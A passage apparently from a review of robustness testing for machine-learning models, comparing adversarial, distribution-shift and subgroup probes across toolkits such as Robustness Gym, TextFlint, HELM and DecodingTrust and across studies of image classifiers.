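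For text, a tester can restrict the attack to edits whose effect on the correct label is known, as CheckList does with its lists of names and places. A list of synonyms is less reliable because a word can have several meanings. If the attack can choose from many words, people should label a sample of the altered texts without seeing the originals. If an edit changes their label too, a change in the model's answer does not show that the attack worked.

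*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the validity of adversarial inputs can matter in tabular data. The tested model detects attacks on computer networks from four features, two of which, the protocol and the connection state, are categories. The table stores each category as a set of columns, with a 1 in the column for the value that applies and a 0 in the others. The model was 99.3% accurate on 1,000 records.

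HopSkipJump, a black-box attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of the model's answers, but it did so by putting numbers as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. When the researchers rounded the results to valid categories and whole numbers, the attack changed 42.9% of the answers. A2PM, an attack that preserves the structure of tables, changed 89.2% and reduced accuracy to 11.3%.

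Their tool, AURORA, reduces an attack's score if its records lie too far from the originals. The limit is

$$T = 2C + \sum_{j} \lvert \mathrm{median}(X_j) \rvert$$

where $C$ is the number of categories and $X_j$ holds the values of numerical feature $j$. Switching one category changes two columns, so this limit allows every category to switch. An attack within the limit keeps its full score. One that exceeds it by $x$, where $x$ is greater than $T$, keeps only the fraction $T/\big(20(x - T/2)\big)$. For the unrestricted attack, $T$ was about 4 and the distance about 147, so its 81.8% shrank to 0.12%.

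AURORA then combines three measures into a score from 0 to 100: how often attacks produce a chosen wrong answer, how often they change any answer, and how far accuracy falls. The model scored 13 under the strongest valid attacks and 73 under the strongest unrestricted ones, so the unrestricted attacks made it look more robust. Silva and colleagues present the 73 as a warning about incorrect testing. The score is high because the penalty brings two of the three measures close to zero, as if the model had resisted the attacks. Discarding invalid attacks and reporting that they provide no evidence would be safer.

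The tool's other score is an average over all the attacks, and the model gets 65 when only the valid ones are included. One of those attacks caused no failures, which raised the average. Robust accuracy, by contrast, can only stay the same or fall when the tester adds another attack.

Some valid records may still be unrealistic. AURORA's rules check each category separately, so a record could pass with a protocol and a connection state that never occur together. The rules also don't check whether a network attack would still work after such a change, so the original label may no longer apply.

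### Do tiny worst-case changes matter in ordinary use?

Croce and colleagues argue that small-perturbation tests are necessary but not sufficient. If a change is too small to alter the correct answer, a model that changes its answer has made a mistake, whatever caused the change. They also cite work in which adversarially trained networks were useful for other purposes, such as learning new tasks and resisting kinds of alteration not seen in training. The geometry described by Ford and colleagues is another reason to expect a connection between robustness to small perturbations and robustness to other alterations, since a model that makes even a few errors on inputs with random noise can have a misclassified point very close to almost every input.

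Sceptics can argue that robust accuracy is a poor guide to both ordinary use and real attacks. The network in the last row of the leaderboard table has 0.0% robust accuracy but still labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, because those images haven't been altered to harm that particular network. Real attackers also rarely have to stay within 3% of an existing picture, and a spammer, for example, can rewrite the whole email.

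Resistance to small changes may reduce ordinary accuracy. Wang compares the usual final layer of a network with one that picks the class whose typical example is nearest. He argues that the usual layer is more sensitive to small differences, which helps it separate similar classes but also gives an attacker more to exploit. In experiments by Taori and colleagues, ResNet-50 networks trained to resist attacks did worse on video frames than the same network with ordinary training.

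The evidence supports the sceptics on one practical point, that high robust accuracy can't replace testing on shifted data. The attack is still useful for ordinary safety, because each harmful input it finds is a real error that a developer can examine. If the contract concerns deliberate attacks, the tester should choose a threat model that matches what those attackers can do. For a spam filter, that would include rewriting the message.

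## How do existing suites and toolkits run the probes together?

Toolkits and benchmark suites combine the probes in three ways. In a side-by-side design, the tester runs each probe separately and puts the scores in one report. In a chained design, the tester applies several changes to the same example in sequence and scores only the final result. In a crossed design, the tester runs every combination of conditions, including each change alone and no change, so the results fill a grid.

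The design determines which faults a test can detect. Suppose that 20% of the images in a test set belong to a minority group, and that two models get these results on clean and noisy copies:

| | Majority | Minority | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, clean | 92.5% | 80% | 90% |
| Model R, noisy | 82.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Model S, noisy | 90% | 40% | 80% |

A side-by-side report would show the same ordinary accuracy (90%), minority accuracy on clean images (80%) and overall accuracy on noisy images (80%) for both models. A chained test on noisy minority images would show a difference, with model R at 70% and model S at 40%, but not how much of the loss comes from the noise. In the full grid, noise lowers model R's accuracy by ten points in each group, and model S's by 2.5 points in the majority and 40 in the minority. The 37.5-point difference for model S is an interaction, the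 extra loss that appears when two probes are combined.

The order of the changes in a chain also matters. If one program misspells a word, a later program that replaces words with synonyms may not find it in its dictionary. An attacker who starts with a noisy image can adapt to the noise, but noise added after the attack may undo the attacker's changes.

### Four kinds of test in one report

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues built for fixed edits, could not run attacks, and other tools also had gaps. A developer who wanted several kinds of test therefore had to connect separate programs. In *Robustness Gym*, Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) presented a toolkit for language software that handles four kinds of test. They also found that only 197 (6%) of the 3,301 models on the sharing site Hugging Face in September 2020 came with any information about their evaluation.

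Robustness Gym calls every collection of test examples a "slice", which is a broader meaning than in slice discovery, where a slice is a subgroup. A slice can be any of the following:

| Kind of slice | Example with film reviews |
|---|---|
| Subpopulation | Reviews of fewer than 50 words |
| Transformation | The same reviews with some words replaced by synonyms |
| Attack | Reviews with a meaningless string added because it makes the model fail |
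| Evaluation set | New reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist |

Evaluation sets can serve as the distribution shift probe, since they can come from a different source than the training data. A tester uses the toolkit as follows:

1. Choose what to test, given the aim and the resources. Goel and colleagues recommend subpopulations when computing power is short, because they reuse the model's existing answers, and advise against attacks in that case.
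2. Compute useful facts about each example, such as which names it contains, and store them.
3. Build slices from the examples and the stored facts.
4. Collect the slices in a test bench, which records where each slice came from and how the tester built it, so that others can repeat the test.
5. Print a report that compares the model's performance across all the slices.

The report also shows how often the model gives each answer. One sample report covers a BERT model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Typing errors lowered its accuracy and made it answer "contradiction" much more often, a shift that an accuracy score alone would not show.

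The standard report shows the probes' results side by side, but users can also chain steps. For example, a user can select the 10% of sentence pairs that differ most in length and then alter the words in those pairs.

### Three hours with a commercial model

Goel and colleagues tried the toolkit with a member of the Salesforce team behind a commercial sentiment model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. The researchers could send the model texts but could not inspect it, and they ran everything on a laptop without a graphics processor. In three hours they tested the model on 172 subpopulations, four transformations and one outside dataset.

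| Test | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| Texts containing any of nine identity-related words | No loss |
| Texts on particular topics | Losses of up to 18% |
| Typing errors and paraphrases | Loss of 6% |
| An outside sentiment dataset | Loss of 5% |

Performance fell on 12 of the 172 subpopulations. The largest losses were on certain topics, although the team had mainly worried about bias against identity groups, so the breadth of the test was useful. The researchers ran no attacks, so it wasn't a full combined stress test.

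They call the 12 losses significant but describe no statistical test. If none of the 172 groups had a real weakness, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about nine of them by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for an 18% loss, unless the group was very small. The participant rated the toolkit highly for ease of use, but one of the researchers had operated it while sharing a screen, so the rating is weak evidence of how easy a new user would find it.

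### Comparing commercial services on the same slices

Goel and colleagues also compared systems for entity linking, the task of finding the names in a text and matching each one to the right Wikipedia article. In "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", for instance, the first "Lincoln" refers to a car maker and the second to a city in Nebraska. They tested services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, three academic systems, and a simple rule that always picks the most popular article for a name.

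On 100,000 names from Wikipedia, the academic system Bootleg found the right article most often. It scored 12 points higher than Microsoft's service, which led the other two commercial services by more than 16. On the most popular names, however, Google's service beat Microsoft's by more than 11 points. Every system did worse on rare names. On a second dataset, AIDA, the simple rule beat all the commercial services by 1.7 points and made similar errors to theirs, which suggests that they often returned the most popular answer and ignored the context. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that Bootleg's consistency may be partly due to the choice of slices, because the Wikipedia slices came from the paper that introduced Bootleg.

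On AIDA, Google's score was 54.1% on sentences in which every name had a capital letter and 38.2% on sentences in which none did. Microsoft's fell from 66.0% to 35.7%. The two groups contain different sentences, so those without capitals may also be harder for other reasons. To isolate the effect of capitalisation, a tester could use a transformation to put the names in the capitalised sentences into lower case, then run the services again. This kind of follow-up is a good reason to have subgroup tests and transformations in the same toolkit.

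In *Personalized Benchmarking with the Ludwig Benchmarking Toolkit*, Narayan, Molino and colleagues (2021) connected Robustness Gym to TextAttack, a library of attacks on text. Their tool also trains the models and can use the same data and the same search for good settings for each one, so differences in training are less likely to explain differences in the scores. In a comparison of seven models on nine text classification datasets, BERT was the least robust to attacks. The tool places subgroup and adversarial tests side by side, but Narayan and colleagues note that their definition of robustness leaves out some kinds of distribution shift.

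### TextFlint and the difference between edits and attacks

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) built *TextFlint*, a larger collection of tests for English and Chinese text. It has 20 general transformations (such as typing errors), 60 that apply only to particular tasks, and 16 attack methods. It can also select subgroups by text length, fluency, the phrases a text contains, or gender. The team applied the transformations to 24 existing datasets to produce 6,903 new ones, and tested 95 models in more than 67,000 evaluations.

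The team could prepare these datasets in advance because a transformation depends only on the text. An attack needs a model to run against, because it uses the model's prediction scores to guide its search.

Prepared edits give every model the same texts, so results are easy to compare, and the tester runs each model only once per altered text. An attack needs many runs per example and produces different texts for each model. Reusing the texts from an attack on one model to test another takes less computation, but it can miss the second model's weaknesses, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with random networks. Anyone can train a model on a published set of edited texts, but memorising examples is less useful against a new attack.

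The table shows some average results from TextFlint. The scores are accuracy for the first three tasks, exact matches for questions about a passage, and F1 for finding names. (F1 is a measure that penalises both missed names and false ones.)

| Task and edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion about one aspect of a restaurant: reverse that opinion | 86.8% | 31.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another: change a number | 86.0% | 50.6% |
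| Does one sentence follow from another: use synonyms | 87.2% | 80.7% |
| Questions about a passage: move the answer | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| Questions about a passage: add a distracting sentence | 74.6% | 28.3% |
| Finding names: join several texts together | 91.1% | 89.5% |
| Finding names: use unfamiliar names | 91.1% | 64.3% |

Edits designed for a particular task often lowered scores the most, although moving the answer or joining texts made little difference. A suite with only general edits could therefore miss serious faults. Starting scores vary within a task because each edit applies only to some examples (changing a number requires an example that contains one). A fair comparison scores the model on both the edited examples and their originals, as TextFlint does.

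Tests of the same attribute can also give conflicting results. When Gui and colleagues replaced people's names with female names, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by roughly 10%. But in their subgroup test on the same task, models were on average more accurate on texts with female pronouns (88.0%) than on those with male pronouns (86.0%). The subgroup test compares different texts, so the gap may reflect differences in difficulty. The name test avoids this problem by altering the same texts, but Gui and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar names could explain the drop. Repeating it with equally unfamiliar male names would help separate the effect of gender from that of unfamiliarity.

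### Did people find the altered texts acceptable?

Gui and colleagues paid native speakers to rate about 50,000 original and altered texts. For each edit and task, three people rated 100 pairs from 1 to 5 on plausibility (whether a text was natural and made sense) and grammaticality (whether it followed the rules of the language).

Most task-specific edits changed the ratings only slightly. Changing numbers, for example, raised average plausibility from 3.14 to 3.21. Joining unrelated texts had a larger effect, lowering plausibility from 4.14 to 3.54, but hardly affected grammaticality. Among the general edits, simulated scanning errors, misspellings and changes of tense lowered the ratings, as expected from edits that add mistakes.

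These ratings are useful, but neither scale measures whether the original answer is still correct, so they can't replace human labels for the altered texts. An average over 100 pairs can also hide a few badly broken texts.

### What happens when edits are chained?

TextFlint users can specify a chain of edits in a settings file. Gui and colleagues tested two such chains, each made of two edits, on several models and also measured each edit alone. The table shows the average losses in points.

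| | Task-specific edit | General edit | Sum of the two | Both edits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names (unfamiliar names, misspellings) | 26.7 | 13.6 | 40.3 | 32.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another (numbers, synonyms) | 35.4 | 6.5 | 41.9 | 37.7 |

Together, the edits did more harm than either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. This is expected, because a model that already fails on an example after one edit can't lose the same point again. A second baseline assumes that each edit removes a fixed share of the remaining score. This would put the score for finding names at about 54.7% and the score for the sentence task at 46.8%, but the actual scores were higher, at 58.7% and 48.3%. Measured against either baseline, the combination shows no sign of extra harm.

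Gui and colleagues report one exception, but it seems to rest on a wrong figure. They write that TENER, a name-finding model, lost 45.56 points under both edits, more than the sum of its losses from unfamiliar names (20.18) and misspellings (11.03). Elsewhere in the same paper, TENER's loss from unfamiliar names is 35.68, and 20.18 is the loss for a different model. With 35.68, the sum is 46.71, which is more than the combined loss, so TENER is no longer an exception. Two other models have identical scores for the combined edits to two decimal places, which is another reason to be careful with the results for individual models.

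Both chains combine one edit with another, so they provide no evidence about how an edit interacts with a subgroup or an attack.

### HELM measures several properties on the same examples

Language models can do many tasks from a written prompt, without separate training for each, which made broader test suites possible. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. Before HELM, models had results on an average of 17.9% of its 16 core tasks. HELM raised that average to 96.0%.

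"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) measures seven properties on each core task where possible, including accuracy, robustness and fairness. It runs these probes side by side, applying one kind of measurement to one task at a time. It does not test, for instance, whether typing errors hurt performance more for one group of speakers than for another.

HELM's main robustness score uses mild edits that keep the meaning, such as misspellings and changes in capitalisation. For each example, it takes the model's worst result over a fixed list of edits:

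$$\text{robustness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j}\, s\big(f(T_j(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $T_j$ is an edit, $f$ is the model, and $s$ scores its answer against the correct one, $y_i$. The formula resembles robust accuracy, but it takes the minimum over a short list of edits instead of everything an attacker could try. It is stricter than CheckList's failure rate, which averages over edited pairs. For two tasks, HELM also uses edits that should change the answer.

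Liang and colleagues give two reasons for not measuring the other forms of robustness. Testing for distribution shift requires datasets with suitable labels and knowledge of the training data, which many companies keep secret. Adversarial attacks require many queries that adapt to each model. HELM already used about 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models process), which required $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of graphics processor time for open ones. If an attack needed 100 queries for every one of HELM's, it would use more than 1.7 billion queries.

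To measure fairness, HELM edits the text, for example by replacing Standard American English words with African American English ones or by changing gendered terms. It also compares accuracy across groups. The edits work on almost any dataset, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that changing a few words does not reproduce how another group writes. The group comparison uses people's real texts but covers only the groups that the dataset labels.

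Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across the models. Some of this correlation probably comes from how the measures are defined, since a model that gets a question wrong will usually still get it wrong after a typing error. There were large exceptions, such as TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with 530 billion parameters. It was the third most accurate on questions about stories, but mild edits reduced its score from 72.6% to 38.9%.

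HELM also found gaps between dialects when it compared real texts. It measured how well models predicted Twitter posts in bits per byte, where lower is better. Meta's OPT had the best overall result but needed 1.506 bits per byte for posts in White English and 2.114 for posts in African American English, about 40% more. Other models had similar gaps. The dataset assigned posts to groups by users' locations, so the labels are approximate, and some of the gap could come from differences in what people wrote about.

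### DecodingTrust adds attacks and shift

*DecodingTrust* (2023) covers more of the three probes but far fewer models, focusing on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its eight areas include adversarial robustness, robustness to data unlike the training data, and fairness. Another area tests whether misleading worked examples in the prompt cause errors, a kind of attack that ordinary image classifiers don't face. The remaining areas are toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and machine ethics. Bo Li, one of the researchers, said in AIhub's *Interview with Bo Li* (2024) that the team developed separate attack-style tests for each area, so the basic design runs the probes side by side.

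GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks, but more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. One suggested explanation is that GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. A developer who ran only the standard benchmarks would therefore have chosen the model that was more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

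These findings concern models from 2022 and 2023 and don't apply to current ones. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), which reviews six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, describes *DecodingTrust* and TrustLLM, a similar suite from 2024, as snapshots. HELM's creators planned to keep adding models and tasks, and there is now a smaller version called HELM-lite. Its ten tasks, listed in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), cover areas such as general knowledge, medicine, law, translation and mathematics. HELM-lite takes less computing power than HELM's full set of 42 tasks, but it also offers fewer chances to find differences between groups. For the *Pitfalls* paper, researchers deliberately trained "cheating" models on all ten public test sets, which illustrates how a fixed suite can become a poor test once its questions are available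 for training.

### What would it take to fill the grid?

The table compares the five suites. None of them has a grid of all three probes as its standard output.

| | Subgroups | Distribution shift | Attacks | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness Gym | Yes | Yes, with outside datasets | Yes | Side by side, with optional chains |
| TextFlint | Yes | Mainly through edits | Yes | Side by side, with chains of edits |
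| Ludwig Benchmarking Toolkit | Yes | Not in its definition of robustness | Yes | Side by side |
| HELM | Where labels exist | No | No, only a fixed list of mild edits | Side by side on the same examples |
| *DecodingTrust* | Through fairness tests | Yes | Yes | Side by side |

A tester can fill part of the grid with results from a side-by-side suite. If the suite saves whether the model was right on each altered example, the tester can sort those results by subgroup without rerunning the model. For an adversarial attack, this gives robust accuracy for every subgroup whose labels were recorded. The tester should use the original example's subgroup, because an edit can change the attribute that defines it. For example, adding a sentence can turn a short text into a long one.

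Combining attacks with distribution shift takes much more computation than testing on shifted data alone, because every shifted example needs its own search for an adversarial change. ImageNet-C has 75 corrupted versions of each photograph. An ordinary test on these and the clean original runs the model 76 times per photograph, while a 100-step attack on each version would need 7,600 gradient calculations. A tester with limited computing time could attack only the clean images and a few realistic corruptions, using the same photographs in each condition so that differences between photographs don't distort the comparison. People would also need to check that the object is still recognisable after both changes, since an adversarial change that is harmless on a clear photograph may hide the object in a badly blurred one.

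## Do the three kinds of failure go together?

If models that resist one kind of failure also resisted the others, a tester could run only the easiest probe. Testing this requires scores on several probes for many models. It is a separate question whether applying two probes at once does extra harm, because the two scores can rise and fall together across models even if the combination does extra harm to each model.

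### Nine measures on 326 image classifiers

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?*, compared 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. (The paper that introduced CheckList has the same main title but is unrelated.) They recorded each model's accuracy, its number of parameters and seven other measures:

| Measure | What it captures |
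|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks |
| Corruption robustness | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
| Out-of-domain robustness | Accuracy on renditions, sketches, restyled photographs, outlines and silhouettes |
| Class balance | How evenly accuracy and confidence are spread over the classes |
| Calibration error | The gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right |
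| Object focus | How little accuracy depends on the background |
| Shape bias | How often the model goes by shape when shape and texture conflict |

The three robustness measures are relative accuracies, meaning accuracy under stress divided by ordinary accuracy. Class balance is the closest of the nine to a subgroup test, with each class as a group. For accuracy it equals

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(A_c - A)^2}$$

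where $C$ is the number of classes, $A_c$ the accuracy on class $c$ and $A$ the overall accuracy. Hesse and colleagues calculate the same quantity for confidence and take the geometric mean of the two.

They then computed rank correlations between the measures. More accurate models tended to have better class balance, out-of-domain robustness and adversarial robustness, and the link with class balance was strong. But adversarial robustness had no significant correlation with robustness to corruptions (p = 0.84) or with out-of-domain robustness (p = 0.15), so in this collection it was a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model would keep under shift.

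That near-zero correlation combines opposite patterns in two families of models. Models with more adversarial robustness tended to be less robust to both kinds of shift if they were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, but more robust if they were transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another. The negative relation appeared only in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet alone, not in those trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. A tester who wants to substitute one probe for another would therefore need to check the correlation within the relevant family of models.

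### What different training methods change

Models in a correlation across hundreds of models differ in many design choices at once, so Hesse and colleagues also compared models trained with a particular method to similar models with ordinary training. The table gives the averages with and without each method, including a second measurement of adversarial robustness using AutoAttack.

| | Adversarial training (11 models) | Self-supervised start (25) | Long "A1" training (19) | Vision-language training (24) |
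|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 0.74 |
| Robustness to FGSM and PGD | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.18 → 0.10 |
| Robustness to AutoAttack | 0.04 → 0.68 | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.09 → 0.01 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| Out-of-domain robustness | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.56 → 1.00 |
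| Class balance | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.75 | 0.79 → 0.90 |

Self-supervised pretraining on unlabeled images, followed by full training on ImageNet, comes closest to improving everything at once, although models trained this way show no gain in adversarial robustness when tested with AutoAttack. Vision-language models such as CLIP gained most under changes of style and had much better class balance, but they became easier to attack.

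The A1 recipe trains a model for 600 passes through the data and adds several modern refinements. It looks like a sharp conflict between probes, with robustness to attack nearly quadrupling while robustness to corruption collapses. But AutoAttack leaves these models with only 5% of their accuracy, so most of the apparent gain comes from using a weak attack. (Adversarially trained models score *higher* under AutoAttack than under the weaker attacks, so the two tests probably allowed changes of different sizes, and the rows are best read separately.)

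Hesse and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves adversarial and out-of-domain robustness but harms accuracy and class balance, though their evidence for the effects on out-of-domain robustness and class balance is weak. The rise in out-of-domain robustness from 0.60 to 0.63 isn't statistically significant, even at their loosest threshold (p < 0.2), and the fall in class balance has a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1.

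Multiplying the relative scores by accuracy on ordinary images also reverses the ranking on out-of-domain images. Ordinary models get about 0.60 × 0.82 = 49% of the out-of-domain images right, and adversarially trained ones about 0.63 × 0.74 = 47%. These are products of averages, so they are only approximate, but they suggest that adversarially trained models keep slightly more of their accuracy in relative terms while starting from a lower level. On corrupted images, the same calculation gives about 54% for ordinary models and 46% for adversarially trained ones.

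### Why ARES-Bench found a trade-off

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, were more negative about adversarial training. They report a trade-off between adversarial robustness and robustness to shift for a given architecture. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, tests 55 ImageNet models on three ordinary or nearly ordinary test sets, seven shifted ones and a range of attacks.

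The source of the disagreement can be checked using the published accuracies. Liu and colleagues tested eleven architectures with both ordinary and adversarial training. The table shows how adversarial training changed their accuracy on six of the shifted test sets. It also shows how many of the eleven improved in accuracy, and how many improved when that accuracy is divided by ordinary accuracy.

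| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | Average change (points) | Improved, raw accuracy | Improved, relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons and other renditions | +7.0 | 10 | 11 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Artificially changed style | +4.7 | 11 | 11 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | +3.4 | 8 | 10 |
| ObjectNet | Backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | −7.7 | 0 | 0 |
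| ImageNet-V | Difficult viewpoints | −6.6 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because a classifier failed on them | −12.3 | 1 | 1 |

On the seventh, ImageNet-C, the official score got worse for ten of the eleven.

The choice of test sets explains most of the disagreement. Adversarial training usually helped when the image's style changed and nearly always hurt when the viewpoint or surroundings changed. Hesse and colleagues measured out-of-domain performance only on test sets that change the style, including the three at the top of the table. ARES-Bench includes both kinds of change.

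Dividing by ordinary accuracy matters less, but it can decide the result when the difference is small. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 23.0% to 21.8% after adversarial training. Its ordinary accuracy fell more, from 75.9% to 66.1%, so its relative accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.0%. On ObjectNet, both accuracy and relative accuracy fell.

Reliance on shape probably explains the difference between the two kinds of test set. In the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, adversarial training raised shape bias from 0.29 to 0.72. A model that relies on outlines should cope better with a drawing of a chair, which lacks the usual texture. It gains less on a photograph of a chair from above, because the outline has changed. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation and also found that adversarially trained models rely more on coarse patterns in an image than on fine detail.

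Liu and colleagues average each model's results over ten test sets, but three of these are ordinary or close to it, so the average somewhat exaggerates the trade-off. Adversarial training lowers ResNet-50's average from 34.1 to 30.2 over all ten sets, and from 17.1 to 15.7 over the seven shifted sets alone. But it raised the average for both sizes of vision transformer (ViT) tested. Liu and colleagues suspect that the attacked images served as useful extra training data for ViT, which has few built-in assumptions about images.

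Hesse and colleagues cite a later version of the ARES-Bench study as having found a *positive* correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to shift. In their own tests on a similar set of models, they found correlations of 0.65 for corruptions and 0.69 for out-of-domain images. These results are compatible with the trade-off in the 2023 version, because the correlations are across many architectures, while the trade-off concerns one architecture trained in two ways. For example, adversarially trained Swin-L, a large transformer, beats adversarially trained ResNet-50 both under AutoAttack (62.3% to 34.1%) and on ObjectNet (18.2% to 9.1%), but adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's own accuracy on ObjectNet by almost nine points.

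The size of the attacks used in training may also matter. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) reports that adversarial training improved accuracy on every type of corruption in ImageNet-C, which is nearly the opposite of the ARES-Bench result. According to its analysis, training with small attacks makes a model more robust and lowers ordinary accuracy only a little, so accuracy under corruption rises. Larger attacks lower ordinary accuracy more and can reduce accuracy under corruption. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the paper reports that adversarial training lowered accuracy under fog, brightness and contrast changes.

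### How much is just general ability?

A model that is good at recognising objects has an advantage on every test, and this alone can make the results look related. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard on corrupted images, newly collected images and images from another source. Models with higher accuracy on adversarial inputs also tended to have higher accuracy on all three. But these models often had higher ordinary accuracy too, which could explain much of the relation.

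*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) supports that reading. Among measures taken on ordinary data, classification error best predicted error under shift. Other measures also correlated with error under shift, but they added no significant information once the researchers adjusted for classification error. Error on a different shifted dataset was an even better predictor, so a tester who can't collect data from the intended setting may learn more from another shifted dataset than from further measurements on ordinary data.

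A model's general ability doesn't protect it from attacks, though. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested CARD-Deck, which at the time led RobustBench's separate ranking for corrupted images. The table compares its results on CIFAR-10 and shifted versions of that dataset with those of a network that had standard adversarial training.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Robust accuracy |
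|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% |

CARD-Deck is 19 points better under shift but has almost no resistance to attack. A tester who measured only performance under shift would choose it, and that would be the right choice for an application that nobody attacks.

Results can also differ between attacks. Li and colleagues tested models against attacks not used in training. Robust accuracy under the usual limit on the size of changes to the image predicted fairly well how models did under larger limits or a different measure of size. It had almost no relation to robustness against an attack that slightly bends the image. One model ranked 70th on the usual attack but 3rd when the ranking included unfamiliar attacks and shifted data.

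### Interaction

All the comparisons so far concern separate scores. Measuring an interaction takes a crossed design, with neither stress, each one alone, and both.

Suppose a model gets 95% of group A right on ordinary data and 90% under shift, and its accuracy on group B falls from 93% to 78%. Writing $a_g$ for ordinary accuracy on group $g$ and $a'_g$ for accuracy under shift, the interaction is

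$$I = (a_B - a'_B) - (a_A - a'_A) = (93 - 78) - (95 - 90) = 10$$

Group B loses 15 points and group A loses 5, so the interaction is 10 points. If group B had also lost only 5 points, it would have scored 88%. The same formula works when an attack replaces the shift. To test shift and attack together, the tester compares ordinary and shifted data instead of two groups, and measures how much more accuracy the attack removes on the shifted data. An interaction of zero means that the combined loss is the sum of the separate losses.

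The choice of scale can change the conclusion. If accuracy fell from 99% to 98% in group A and from 90% to 80% in group B, the interaction would be 9 percentage points. But the error rate would have doubled in both groups, so judged by the relative change in errors, the shift could count as affecting them equally. The probit scale is a compromise, because it treats a move from 50% to 60% as smaller than one from 85% to 95%.

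In the original example, the choice of scale makes little difference. An equal loss on the probit scale would leave group B at 86.7% accuracy, and doubling its error rate would leave it at 86%. Its actual accuracy of 78% is well below both.

### Shift combined with attack

OODRobustBench is a large test of adversarial attacks and distribution shift together. Li and colleagues ran 60,700 adversarial evaluations on 706 models trained to resist attacks. They attacked each model on its ordinary test set and on 79 shifted ones, made up of 15 corruptions at five severities and four natural shifts. The final score gives equal weight to the corruptions and the natural shifts. Because AutoAttack would take too long for 80 runs per model, they used a different attack that is about 32 times faster and gave similar results in their checks.

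The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models, named after their training methods. The last two columns show the results of applying the interaction formula and the probit comparison to the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary → shifted | Robust accuracy, ordinary → shifted | Interaction (points) | Shifted robust accuracy if the probit loss were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 9.1 | 40.5% |
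| HAT | 88.1% → 69.4% | 60.9% → 35.1% | 7.1 | 34.6% |
| AWP | 88.2% → 69.8% | 60.1% → 38.2% | 3.5 | 34.1% |
| TRADES | 84.9% → 66.5% | 52.6% → 31.6% | 2.6 | 29.4% |
| FBF | 83.3% → 64.9% | 43.3% → 25.3% | −0.4 | 22.6% |

BDM, which has the highest robust accuracy on ordinary data, loses 17.2 points of accuracy and 26.3 points of robust accuracy under shift. Measured in percentage points, shift and adversarial inputs clearly interact, and the interaction is larger for the more robust models. Li and colleagues similarly found that the models with the highest robust accuracy lost the most under shift, and they describe further progress as having diminishing returns.

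On the probit scale, the interaction disappears. All five models have slightly higher robust accuracy under shift than an equal loss on that scale would predict. A likely reason is that BDM classifies most ordinary images correctly by a comfortable margin, so a moderate shift causes it to misclassify only some of them. Under attack, many more images are close to being misclassified, so the same shift causes more errors. The calculation is rough because each shifted score averages many test sets, but it doesn't suggest that shift makes these models unusually vulnerable to attack. Someone who deploys BDM still needs to know that its robust accuracy under shift is 44.4%, far below both its ordinary robust accuracy and its accuracy under shift.

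Separate tests for shift and attack can miss a weakness that appears when the two are combined. HAT and AWP differ by only 0.1 points in ordinary accuracy and 0.4 in accuracy under shift, and HAT's robust accuracy is 0.8 points higher. With shift and attack together, however, HAT is 3.1 points worse. The cause seems to be image noise. Gaussian noise lowers HAT's robust accuracy by 46 points, compared with 9 for the average model, and two other kinds of noise have a similar effect. HAT's ordinary accuracy can't have fallen as much under noise, or its overall accuracy under shift would be clearly lower than AWP's.

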